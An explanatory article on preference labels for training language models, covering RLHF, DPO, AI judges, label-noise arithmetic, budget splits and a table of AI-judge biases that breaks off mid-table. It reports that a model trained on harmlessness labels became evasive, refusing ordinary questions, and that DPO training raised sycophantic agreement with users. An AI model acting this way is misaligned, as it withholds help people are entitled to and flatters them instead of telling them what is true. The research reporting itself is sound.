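# AI preference labels in training: how reliable they are, and how to divide a budget between generating candidates and labelling them

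## How preference labels are made, used and paid for

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt was judged better. Developers of language models collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels and use them to train their models to produce more of what the labels favour. At first people made the labels. Now a second language model, called an AI judge, often makes them instead. This costs a small fraction of what a person would charge, but the judge may not always pick the better answer.

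Generating the answers to be compared, called candidates, is a minor expense when each label costs a dollar, but it may cost more than the labelling when each label costs a fifth of a cent. A developer then has to decide whether to spend the next dollar on labels or candidates. That decision depends on more than label accuracy, since even a perfectly accurate label can be a poor buy if the two answers are nearly identical.

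### From one comparison to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, developers rarely stop there because good example answers are expensive to write and qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct version to imitate. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

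The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One candidate answer, from Flan-T5-XXL, is just a name, Jacob Zuma. The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and recommends checking the latest sources. The person giving feedback preferred GPT-4's answer. The label consists of the prompt, the two answers and a mark on the preferred one, with no reason attached. The preferred answer is more up to date, but it is also longer and more hedged, and a model could learn to favour any of these traits from this pair. Training can separate correctness from length only across many pairs, including some in which a short answer is preferred.

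To turn labels into something a model can learn from, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r, and makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore show how the answers to a prompt rank and how far apart they are, but not how good any of them is in absolute terms.

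The older way to train a model on preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, often a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single score, r. The training loss for each labelled pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The model in training, known as the policy, then writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards answers that score well. A penalty, whose strength β the developers choose, keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained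 on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The same paper introduced a shorter route, direct preference optimization or DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the best policy under the penalty has an exact form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, that formula expresses the reward through the policy. Writing π for the policy's probability of an answer y and π_ref for the reference model's,

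r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term involves a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and there the term cancels. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, what remains is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) ] )

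At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls to 0.626 with β at 0.1. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on the pairs that the policy orders most wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

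DPO is simpler and takes less compute because it learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates nothing during training. A reward model can score new answers that no labeller saw, so it extends what it learned from the labels, including any mistakes, to those answers. Liu and colleagues judge that a separate reward model can have the advantage when labels are scarce, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent the preferences well.

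### Who makes the labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced AI labels to this pipeline in December 2022. The team, at Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness. They gave a language model a conversation, two candidate replies marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles drawn at random, such as a request to choose the less harmful reply. The label was the probability the model assigned to each letter, so a close call could enter the data as 0.6 instead of 1. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both. This test somewhat favours the AI labels, because the team told its crowdworkers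 to mark down evasive replies, whereas the people who made the earlier harmlessness labels had no such instruction. Training with AI preference labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

Model judges have since become routine in published training recipes. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, count Zephyr, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 among the open models trained on pairs that a judge had scored or ranked. The developers of the next OLMo generation built some of their pairs without a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 pairs, made for the reasoning model, in which an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was treated as better than one from its 0.6-billion-parameter sibling. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists other Olmo 3 data used for DPO: 125,000 judge-free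 pairs of this kind, 125,000 pairs with a GPT model as judge and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, programs check the mathematics and code, and a Qwen3 judge scores open-ended chat. For the chip company NVIDIA's models, human labels help train the reward model. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from two human-annotated collections. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers combined human preferences with synthetic safety data to train a reward model that is itself a language model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows a similar plan, with a judge that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. It compares every pair of answers to a prompt, which for 16 answers would mean 120 comparisons. No human workforce could keep up with that during a training run, so the human labels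 are used to build the judge instead.

### Random error and systematic bias

How much a wrong label hurts depends on why it is wrong. Suppose that a share p of careful labellers would prefer answer A to answer B. This share is rarely 0 or 1, because people differ, and a vote with the minority is no mistake. Now let each label flip with probability e, whatever the answers look like. A label for A can be a true vote for A that survived, with probability p(1 − e), or a true vote for B that flipped, with probability (1 − p)e. Adding the two gives

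observed share for A = (1 − 2e)p + e

With an error rate e of 0.2, a true share of 0.7 appears in the labels as 0.62, and a true share of 0.5 is unchanged. Random error moves the observed shares towards 0.5, but as long as e is below 0.5, the better answer still gets most of the votes. When e is 0.5 the labels carry no information, and when it is higher they favour the worse answer.

More labels can make up for the flipped ones. Suppose the true share of labels favouring one response is 0.6, which is 0.1 above a coin toss. The standard error of a share near one half is about 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of labels, so with 100 labels that lead is two standard errors. If a fifth of the labels flip, the lead shrinks to 0.06, and the same confidence takes 278 labels. When a fraction e of labels flip, close calls need about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels: 1.6 times at e = 0.1,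 2.8 times at 0.2, 6.3 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. Training sets often hold only one label per pair, so the averaging happens across the many pairs that share some feature.

Those multipliers apply to close calls, and they are larger when one answer is strongly preferred. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the information in one clean comparison is proportional to p(1 − p) and also grows with how much the two answers differ in their features. Adding random flips to the calculation gives a multiplier of 2.8 at p = 0.5, as before, but about 5.9 at p = 0.9. The multiplier rises because clean labels on a lopsided pair hardly vary, so the flips add proportionally more variation.

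Systematic bias does not average out as labels accumulate. Suppose a judge adds half a point to the score of whichever answer is longer. Two equally good answers should split the votes evenly, but the longer one wins σ(0.5) of the time, or 62%. After 100 labels the estimate is 62% give or take 10 points, so its gap from 50% is only slightly larger than the margin of error. After 10,000 labels it is 62% give or take one point. The extra spending makes the wrong estimate more precise, and a reward model trained on these labels will more reliably score length as if it were quality. The agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two labellers choose the same answer, is not enough to detect this bias. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs, its disagreements on the rest could be scattered errors, or it could be choosing the longer answer every time.

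Human labels have this problem too. Before *Constitutional AI*, the Anthropic group asked crowdworkers which reply was more harmless. A canned refusal is always harmless, so the workers rewarded refusals, and the assistant learned to dodge controversial questions. Bai and colleagues report that after one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Collecting more labels under the same instructions would only have reinforced this behaviour.

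The Olmo 3 preference pairs made without a judge, in which the bigger model's answer always wins, also seem to be biased. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agrees with users more than doubles after the DPO stage, and that later reinforcement learning does not undo the rise. A model trained only on these pairs ended up more sycophantic than one trained only on the GPT-judged pairs. A fixed rule for choosing winners still introduces bias, because it also favours whatever else the winners have in common.

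### What a budget buys

Every labelled pair costs the generation of N candidates plus the labelling itself. For n pairs,

budget = n × (N × price of a candidate + price of labelling)

Suppose the budget is $1,000, generating a candidate costs $0.001, a human label costs $1 and an AI label costs $0.002. These prices are illustrative, and measured prices vary with the task. A human-labelled pair requires two candidates and one label, so it costs $1.002, and the budget buys 998 pairs. The table gives the other cases, with one labelling call per pair.

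| Labeller | Candidates per prompt (N) | Cost of one pair | Pairs for $1,000 (n) | Share spent on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | $1.002 | 998 | 0.2% |
| Person | 16 | $1.016 | 984 | 1.6% |
| AI judge | 2 | $0.004 | 250,000 | 50% |
| AI judge | 16 | $0.018 | about 55,500 | 89% |

A developer who pays people to label loses only 14 of 998 pairs by going from 2 candidates to 16, so there is little reason not to generate the extra candidates. A developer with an AI judge loses more than three quarters of the pairs. To make up for that, each pair drawn from 16 candidates has to teach the model as much as four and a half pairs drawn from two, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment. The bottom row is also optimistic, because it assumes that something cheaper than the judge chooses which two of the 16 to compare. Using the judge to find the best of 16 takes many more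 calls.

The price of labelling also depends on the method. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that the order of the two answers can sway an AI judge, especially a smaller one, so they asked the judge twice, in both orders, and averaged the results. This raises the number of judge calls per pair, k, from 1 to 2. With two candidates per prompt, it cuts the number of pairs $1,000 buys from 250,000 to about 167,000. With 16 candidates, the number falls only from about 55,500 to 50,000, because generation already accounts for most of the cost. Melikidze and colleagues compare methods that range from annotating no answers per prompt, as in the Qwen3 rule that Olmo 3 uses, to annotating all 30 candidates in their pool. At the illustrative candidate price, $1,000 would buy 500,000 pairs under a rule that needs no judge. A developer may also want people to label some of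 the pairs. If they label h pairs at $1 each, h dollars come off the budget first, so 100 human labels leave enough for 225,000 AI-labelled pairs drawn from two candidates.

Candidates can also cost far more than a tenth of a cent when a model reasons at length before answering. The reasoning models in *Olmo 3* averaged more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer during reinforcement learning. Its developers estimate that generation used about 5 times as much compute as the training updates for the 32-billion-parameter model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. These ratios are relative to training, not judging, and the developers suspect that their hardware setup for the larger model was inefficient. Generation was the bottleneck in their training runs, so they put significant engineering effort into speeding it up.

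Suppose the AI judge flips a fifth of its labels at random and people never err. On close calls, 250,000 AI labels are then as informative as about 90,000 error-free labels, while the same money buys 998 labels from people. The human labels would be more informative only if the judge's error rate reached about 0.47, which is barely better than tossing a coin. This calculation assumes that the last pair is as useful as the first, which is probably untrue. The Olmo 3 developers found that preference tuning worked best when they stopped early, and they treated dataset size as a setting to tune. Even so, the gap is so large that random error can hardly justify paying a dollar for a human label. The justification has to be systematic bias in the AI labels, which collecting more of them will not average away.

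## Google's comparison of AI and human labels, and the objection that the strong model should write the answers

One way to test whether AI labels carry a damaging bias is to train two models on the same pairs of answers, one with labels from people and one with labels from an AI judge, and then ask people which model writes better. Lee and colleagues at Google first reported this test in 2023, using PaLM 2, the company's language models of that year. They had PaLM 2 relabel pairs that people had already labelled. About 92,000 of the pairs were summaries of Reddit posts. The rest came from two Anthropic dialogue datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with over 40,000 training pairs in each. The large version of PaLM 2 was the judge, and the policies and reward models all started from the extra-small version.

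### How the judge labelled a pair

For the summaries, the judge's prompt began with a definition of a good summary, much like the instructions a human labeller would get. It then gave the post, the two candidates numbered 1 and 2, and a request to explain which was better. The judge wrote a rationale, which averaged 61 tokens. Lee and colleagues added the rationale to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and recorded the probabilities of the judge writing "1" or "2" next. They rescaled these two probabilities to sum to one and averaged the results from both orders of the candidates.

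If the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label for A is the average, 0.6. A reward model trained on this soft label has the lowest loss when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.6, which is a gap of 0.41 between the scores. A hard label for A would keep pushing the gap wider, even though the judge's preference reversed with the order. If a judge gave 0.9 to whichever summary came first, every label would average to 0.5 and favour neither summary. The large PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, and the extra-small one did so on 56%.

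More elaborate prompting helped very little. On summaries, AI labels from the plainest prompt matched the human labels 76.1% of the time, and using detailed instructions and asking for a rationale raised this to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. The team also sampled 16 rationales for each order of the two summaries and averaged the verdicts. This raised judge calls per pair, k, from 2 to 32, but agreement fell to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was.

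### How people rated the resulting models

Lee and colleagues then trained one policy on each set of labels and had three people rate the answers for each example. Raters ranked the summaries and the replies in the helpfulness task. For harmlessness, they marked each reply separately as harmless or harmful, because many replies were equally safe and hard to rank. Raters often favour longer answers, so the team also used a logistic regression of wins on relative length to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length.

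| Human rating | Uncorrected | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI-labelled policy preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human-labelled policy preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI-labelled preferred to human-labelled | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI-labelled policy preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human-labelled policy preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI-labelled preferred to human-labelled | 52% | 50% |
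| Replies rated harmless: SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless: human-labelled policy | 76% | 78% |
| Replies rated harmless: AI-labelled policy | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpfulness, the differences between the policies trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels were not statistically significant. If the AI labels had a harmful bias, it was either too small for these raters to notice or one that the human labels shared. Both kinds of label may have favoured longer summaries. The SFT model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 164 for the policy trained on AI labels and 161 for the one trained on human labels.

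The AI labels' lead on harmlessness is harder to interpret. Raters judged only whether a reply was harmless, so a policy that refused more requests would also have scored well. Bai and colleagues had already found that training on human harmlessness labels made a model more evasive, and we can't tell from the harmless rate whether training on AI labels had the same effect here.

The ties are surprising because the reward models were not equally accurate. On human labels that neither had seen, the human-trained reward model for summaries picked the preferred answer 79.3% of the time and the AI-trained one 74.2%. For helpfulness, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. Lee and colleagues also trained two policies on sets of AI labels that differed only in the judge's prompt. The first set agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs and the second on 78.0%. People preferred summaries from the policy trained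 on the second set 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction, even though its reward model was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). This is only one pair of policies, but it suggests that a developer should not choose a labelling method by reward-model accuracy alone.

Larger models agreed with human labels more often. On summaries, agreement was 62.7% for the extra-small PaLM 2, 73.8% for the small one and 78.0% for the large one. Earlier research estimated that human labellers agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of the pairs in this dataset, so the large model looks about as reliable as another person. That comparison may overstate the model's reliability, because Lee and colleagues measured its agreement only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident.

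They estimated the cost of labelling from the 2023 prices of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, rather than those of PaLM 2. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. Each judgement took 830 tokens of reading and 61 of writing, and each pair needed two judgements:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

Google's own annotation service charged about $0.11 for every 50 words a person had to read. A post and its two summaries came to 304 words, so a human label cost $0.67, nearly 12 times as much as an AI label. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the labellers and setting up the judge.

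Lee and colleagues also trained one reward model for summaries on the human-labelled and AI-labelled datasets together. People preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference was not significant, so adding AI labels to the full human set gave no measurable improvement. The team did not test a small human set with a much larger AI one, which a developer might hope to use given these prices, but they suggested it as future work.

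### Paying the strong model to write

Instead of using a strong model to label preferences, a developer can have it write answers for the policy to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argued that this was often the better use. Many open models of the time were trained by SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, then by preference training with GPT-4 as the judge. The second stage improved them a great deal, and developers credited the AI feedback. But GPT-4 had played no part in the first stage, so the improvement might have come from switching to a stronger source of supervision.

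To separate the two explanations, the team held the prompts fixed. They used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations whose answers came from GPT-3.5, and started from several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. The RLAIF version of each model first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts. On the other 90%, GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the partly trained model, and DPO then trained the model on the resulting labels. The other version had no preference training and instead learned to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

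The final test was AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. For most base models, RLAIF raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5's answers. Imitating GPT-4's answers did as well as RLAIF or better for every one of them. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and judged the pairs, the preference stage added little or nothing. The same pattern held with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

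The experiment's design favoured RLAIF because the same model, with the same prompt, produced both the training labels and the final scores, so the policy was trained to the same standard it was scored on. However, GPT-4 may prefer answers that resemble its own, which would help the models that imitated it. No people rated the answers, so the result is weaker evidence about what users would like than Lee and colleagues' human ratings.

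The published version of the paper also tests PPO in place of DPO. With Mistral 7B as the starting model, PPO improved on the SFT model by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO. Imitating GPT-4 still did far better than PPO. Sharma and colleagues suspect that a limited computing budget reduced PPO's gains, so this is a weak test of reinforcement learning.

Sharma and colleagues use a simulation to illustrate one possible reason why imitation would beat training that aims directly at the judge's preferences. The simulation has 100 possible answers, ranked by a known reward. A strong writer's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the writer's answers, and the other learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's answers, labelled according to the true reward. The first policy ends up with a higher average reward because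 the student's pairs contain almost no excellent answers.

The factor exp(r/β) in the formula behind DPO shows how strong this limit is. With β at 0.1, as in the simulation, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 148. If the student starts out a million times less likely to write the better answer than the worse one, it will still be about 6,700 times less likely to do so after training. Lowering β would raise the factor, but it would also make it easier for the policy to exploit errors in the learned reward. When all the candidates are mediocre, the money should go towards a better model to write the answers.

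Better candidates did not help every model, though. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on pairs that included Mistral 7B's answers, and its win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%. Mistral trained on Llama's pairs scored 68.5%, close to the 71.1% it reached on its own. The standard errors were about 1.7 points, so the choice of base model clearly mattered much more than the source of the candidates. The objection also applies only to AI feedback. A hurried person may write a worse answer than the one they would choose, so human comparisons can still be worth buying.

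### What a comparison costs next to an answer

Sharma and colleagues also pointed out that a comparison can cost a model more than an answer does. To write an answer, the model reads only the prompt. To compare two, it has to read the prompt, the judging instructions and both candidates. If the judge's verdict is a single token, the costs are roughly

writing = prompt × input price + answer × output price

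judging = (instructions + prompt + 2 × answer) × input price

where the words stand for numbers of tokens. GPT-4's output price in 2023 was twice its input price, so writing one answer cost as much as reading two. A single judgement was therefore dearer than an answer by the cost of reading the instructions. With a 100-token prompt, 300-token answers and 200 tokens of instructions, writing cost 2.1 cents and judging 2.7 cents. Judging in both orders cost 5.4 cents.

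The gap was larger in Lee and colleagues' summary task, where the posts were long and the answers short. GPT-4 could have read a post and written a summary for roughly 1.5 cents, assuming four tokens for every three words and 100 tokens of instructions. Judging a pair cost 5.7 cents, nearly four times as much.

Other prices can reverse this. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, the 300-token answer costs 1,300 units and a single judgement costs 900, though judging in both orders still costs more, at 1,800. Writing becomes much more expensive when the model reasons at length before it answers and the judge reads only the final text.

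In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) report actual costs, and judging was cheaper than writing. They used GPT-4o, a later and cheaper OpenAI model, on school mathematics problems and paid $0.0023 for each example answer and $0.0011 for each preference label. GPT-4o wrote several solutions per problem and the team kept only the correct ones, which may have raised the price of a usable answer. A small Llama model wrote the candidates for the preference labels, and GPT-4o graded them one at a time instead of reading two together. Whether writing or judging is cheaper depends on the method as well as the price list. Writing and judging have both become much cheaper since Lee and colleagues made their estimate. At GPT-4o's input price of $2.50 per million tokens, reading their two prompts would have cost 0.4 cents instead of 5 cents.

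A developer can also end up paying for both the strong model's answers and its labels. When GPT-4 both wrote answers and judged pairs in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, every preference pair included one GPT-4 answer. At the example prices above, that answer would cost 2.1 cents and the comparison at least 2.7 cents, yet training on the comparisons produced almost no improvement over training the model to imitate the GPT-4 answers.

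### When there is no better writer to imitate

The same objection could apply to Lee and colleagues' main result, since their judge was much larger than their policy. They didn't test whether imitating the large PaLM 2's summaries would have worked better. But they repeated the summary experiment with a judge the same size as the policy, the extra-small PaLM 2. People preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge. The difference was not significant, and after correcting for length both figures were 59%.

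This rules out the idea that AI feedback works only when the judge is a bigger model than the policy, but Sharma and colleagues' broader explanation, that the SFT answers were poor, could still be right. The SFT model learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and raters preferred the summaries of the policy trained with the large judge to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. Even a small judge may be able to recognise when a summary is better than what the average Reddit user writes.

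The small judge did surprisingly well given that it agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. If every disagreement was a random error by the judge, which is a harsh assumption, its error rate e was 0.373. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, its 92,000 labels were then equivalent to about 6,000 error-free ones on close calls, and the large judge's labels to about 29,000. The similar win rates suggest that the extra 23,000 added little on this task, so it is worth checking that a more accurate judge improves the policy before paying for one.

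Lee and colleagues also tested direct-RLAIF, a variant without a reward model. Their reason for removing it was that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers drift away from the ones the reward model was trained on. Instead, the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The score is the average of the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, then rescaled to between −1 and 1. With the extra-small judge, people preferred direct-RLAIF's summaries to SFT's 74% of the time, and to those from ordinary same-size RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction.

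On helpfulness, direct-RLAIF won 66% of comparisons with the SFT model, using exactly the same model as the judge and the starting policy. This is the harder result for Sharma and colleagues' account to explain, since no stronger model was involved. Direct-RLAIF does require more judgements. Labelling all 92,000 summary pairs in both orders takes 184,000, whereas scoring every answer over the policy's eight passes through the training posts would take over 900,000. But each score takes less compute than a pairwise label, because the judge is small, reads one answer and writes no rationale.

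Newer experiments support the idea that preference training can help when imitation cannot. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) filtered a public dataset of AI-labelled pairs to keep only answers from models weaker than Llama 3. Imitating the preferred answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. Training the model to imitate its own answers lowered its average by 1.2 points, while training it to prefer them to a smaller model's answers raised it by 0.4.

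They also ran a toy version of the experiment that shows the mechanism more clearly. A Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it averaged 81.1. Preference training may carry a model far past both answers in a pair because it moves the model in the direction of the difference between them, whereas imitation moves it towards the example.

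*Olmo 3* reports the same contrast in a current reasoning model. Training the SFT model to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse on every evaluation, probably because it had already learned from better data. Training it to prefer those answers to a 0.6-billion-parameter model's gave strong gains in mathematics and code. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, which got worse when they imitated a 4-billion-parameter model's answers but improved through preference training on the same data.

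These results are consistent with those of Sharma and colleagues, who gave the policy a much stronger model to imitate. They show that having another model write the answers stops being an advantage once the policy is as good as that model. They do not show that a judge is always worth paying for, since *Olmo 3* simply assumed that the bigger model's answer was better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Judge-ranked answers from many models raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Part of the gap comes from using more models to write the answers, which helped most policies even without a judge.

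None of these newer studies repeats the original experiment, in which one leading model both writes and judges, or Lee and colleagues' human-rated comparison of AI and human labels. Both results still rest on models from 2023 and early 2024.

### Dividing a budget between answers and pairs

Developers can buy both kinds of data. Raghavendra and colleagues looked for the best split in more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave each model between 100 and 20,000 examples for one of four tasks: summarization, helpfulness, instruction following or school mathematics. SFT answers made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the examples, and the rest were preference pairs for DPO.

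With fewer than 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. As the budget grew, the best split had a larger share of preference pairs. Using a quarter of the examples for SFT and the rest for pairs often worked well. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples split this way did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

Spending nothing on SFT was usually a mistake, especially in mathematics. Giving SFT less than 10% of the budget before DPO improved results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20%. The improvement seems to come from the form of the answers. When asked for the price of a pair of boots, the untrained model gave a single wrong figure and no working. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it attempted steps but kept repeating the same line. After SFT on 1,000 answers and then DPO on 9,000 pairs, it worked through the problem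 in the requested format and got it right. DPO penalises large departures from the reference model, so it helps if the reference model already writes in roughly the right way.

At Raghavendra and colleagues' GPT-4o prices, $10 buys about 4,300 SFT answers or 9,100 preference labels. They found that after some initial SFT, spending more on preference pairs worked better under most cost structures, unless writing an answer was much cheaper than judging a pair. In mathematics, though, even the best split between the two was only modestly better than SFT alone. This fits Sharma and colleagues' argument, because GPT-4o had written the SFT answers and Raghavendra's team had checked that they were correct.

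Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, retested the split on the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They looked for every split that scored within a chosen tolerance of the best one. At a tolerance of 10%, the acceptable SFT shares covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. Splits that worked for small models usually worked for larger ones too, so a developer can use small models to search for one. But a 10% tolerance is generous, because if the best split scores 80, anything above 72 counts as near-optimal, and many gains in this field are smaller than eight points.

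*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a larger drop in performance from leaving out either stage. Its experiment split 20,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning on predicting what proteins do, and scored the results by F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. SFT alone scored 0.28, reinforcement learning alone scored 0.77, and a mixture with 20% SFT scored 0.95. Every mixture from 20% to 80% SFT came within 10% of the best score, similar to what Wang and colleagues found. The smallest nonzero SFT share tested was 20%, so the experiment supports a small SFT stage but does not show that under 10% is enough.

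The finding that SFT leads below about 1,000 examples has been retested less. Wang and colleagues left budgets under 5,000 out of their main analysis because the results were noisy and sometimes got worse as data was added. A developer with only a few hundred examples still has to rely mainly on Raghavendra and colleagues' 2025 runs.

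## Where AI labels depart from human judgement

A summarizer trained on Google's AI labels was as good as one trained on human labels, even though the AI judge disagreed with people on 22% of pairs. That result doesn't show whether the disagreements followed a pattern. Researchers look for patterns by grouping a judge's disagreements by some feature of the answers, or by changing one feature and checking whether the verdict changes. They have found that AI judges tend to favour long answers, tidy formatting and the style of related models, and that on some kinds of task their labels are little better than chance. Human labels have some of the same faults, so a judge that copies those faults will look accurate when people check its labels.

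### Length, position and ten other biases

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare answers that one small model had written to creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. When one answer was much longer than the other, GPT-4 almost always chose it. Because the longer answers might have been better, the team also compared AI labels with human choices in Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer reply, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. The gap in agreement was 33 percentage points for GPT-4 and 43 for GPT-3.5.

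A judge can have a gap that size and still agree with people at a respectable rate overall. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 85% of those pairs but on only 52% of the pairs where they choose the shorter one. Overall agreement is then 72%, close to what two people often achieve. But the judge chooses the longer answer in 70% of pairs, while people choose it in 60%.

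Position bias is easier to handle than length bias because the developer controls the order of the answers. If the order is random, a judge that leans towards the first answer adds random error to the labels but doesn't favour any particular kind of answer. Shuffling doesn't reduce length bias, because an answer is the same length in either position.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 12 biases with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. The benchmark began with pairs of answers that people had labelled. For seven of the biases, a Gemini model rewrote both answers, adding a feature such as confident wording to the worse one and removing it from the better one. A stronger Gemini model then discarded any pair in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. Two PhD students checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that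 the better answer was still better in 97.

The benchmark's main score is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. The table shows this score for a strong general model, a small general model and a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model scores each answer separately, so three of the tests do not apply to it.

| Change to the pair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
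|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer made longer | 11.2% | 41.2% | 15.5% |
| Worse answer placed first | 9.6% | 45.8% | n/a |
| Worse answer given attractive formatting | 22.1% | 22.4% | 20.4% |
| Worse answer made more assertive | 5.9% | 17.7% | 6.3% |
| Worse answer made to flatter or agree with the user | 8.1% | 26.9% | 13.7% |
| Worse answer given a more positive tone | 5.5% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Worse answer given citations or authorities | 3.1% | 12.9% | 3.6% |
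| Worse answer given specific-looking details | 1.7% | 12.5% | 7.9% |
| Prompt says most people prefer the worse answer | 19.5% | 21.7% | n/a |
| "Wait, let me think" inserted before the worse answer | 11.9% | 7.1% | n/a |
| Better answer opens by stating a gender | 10.3% | 21.7% | 15.2% |
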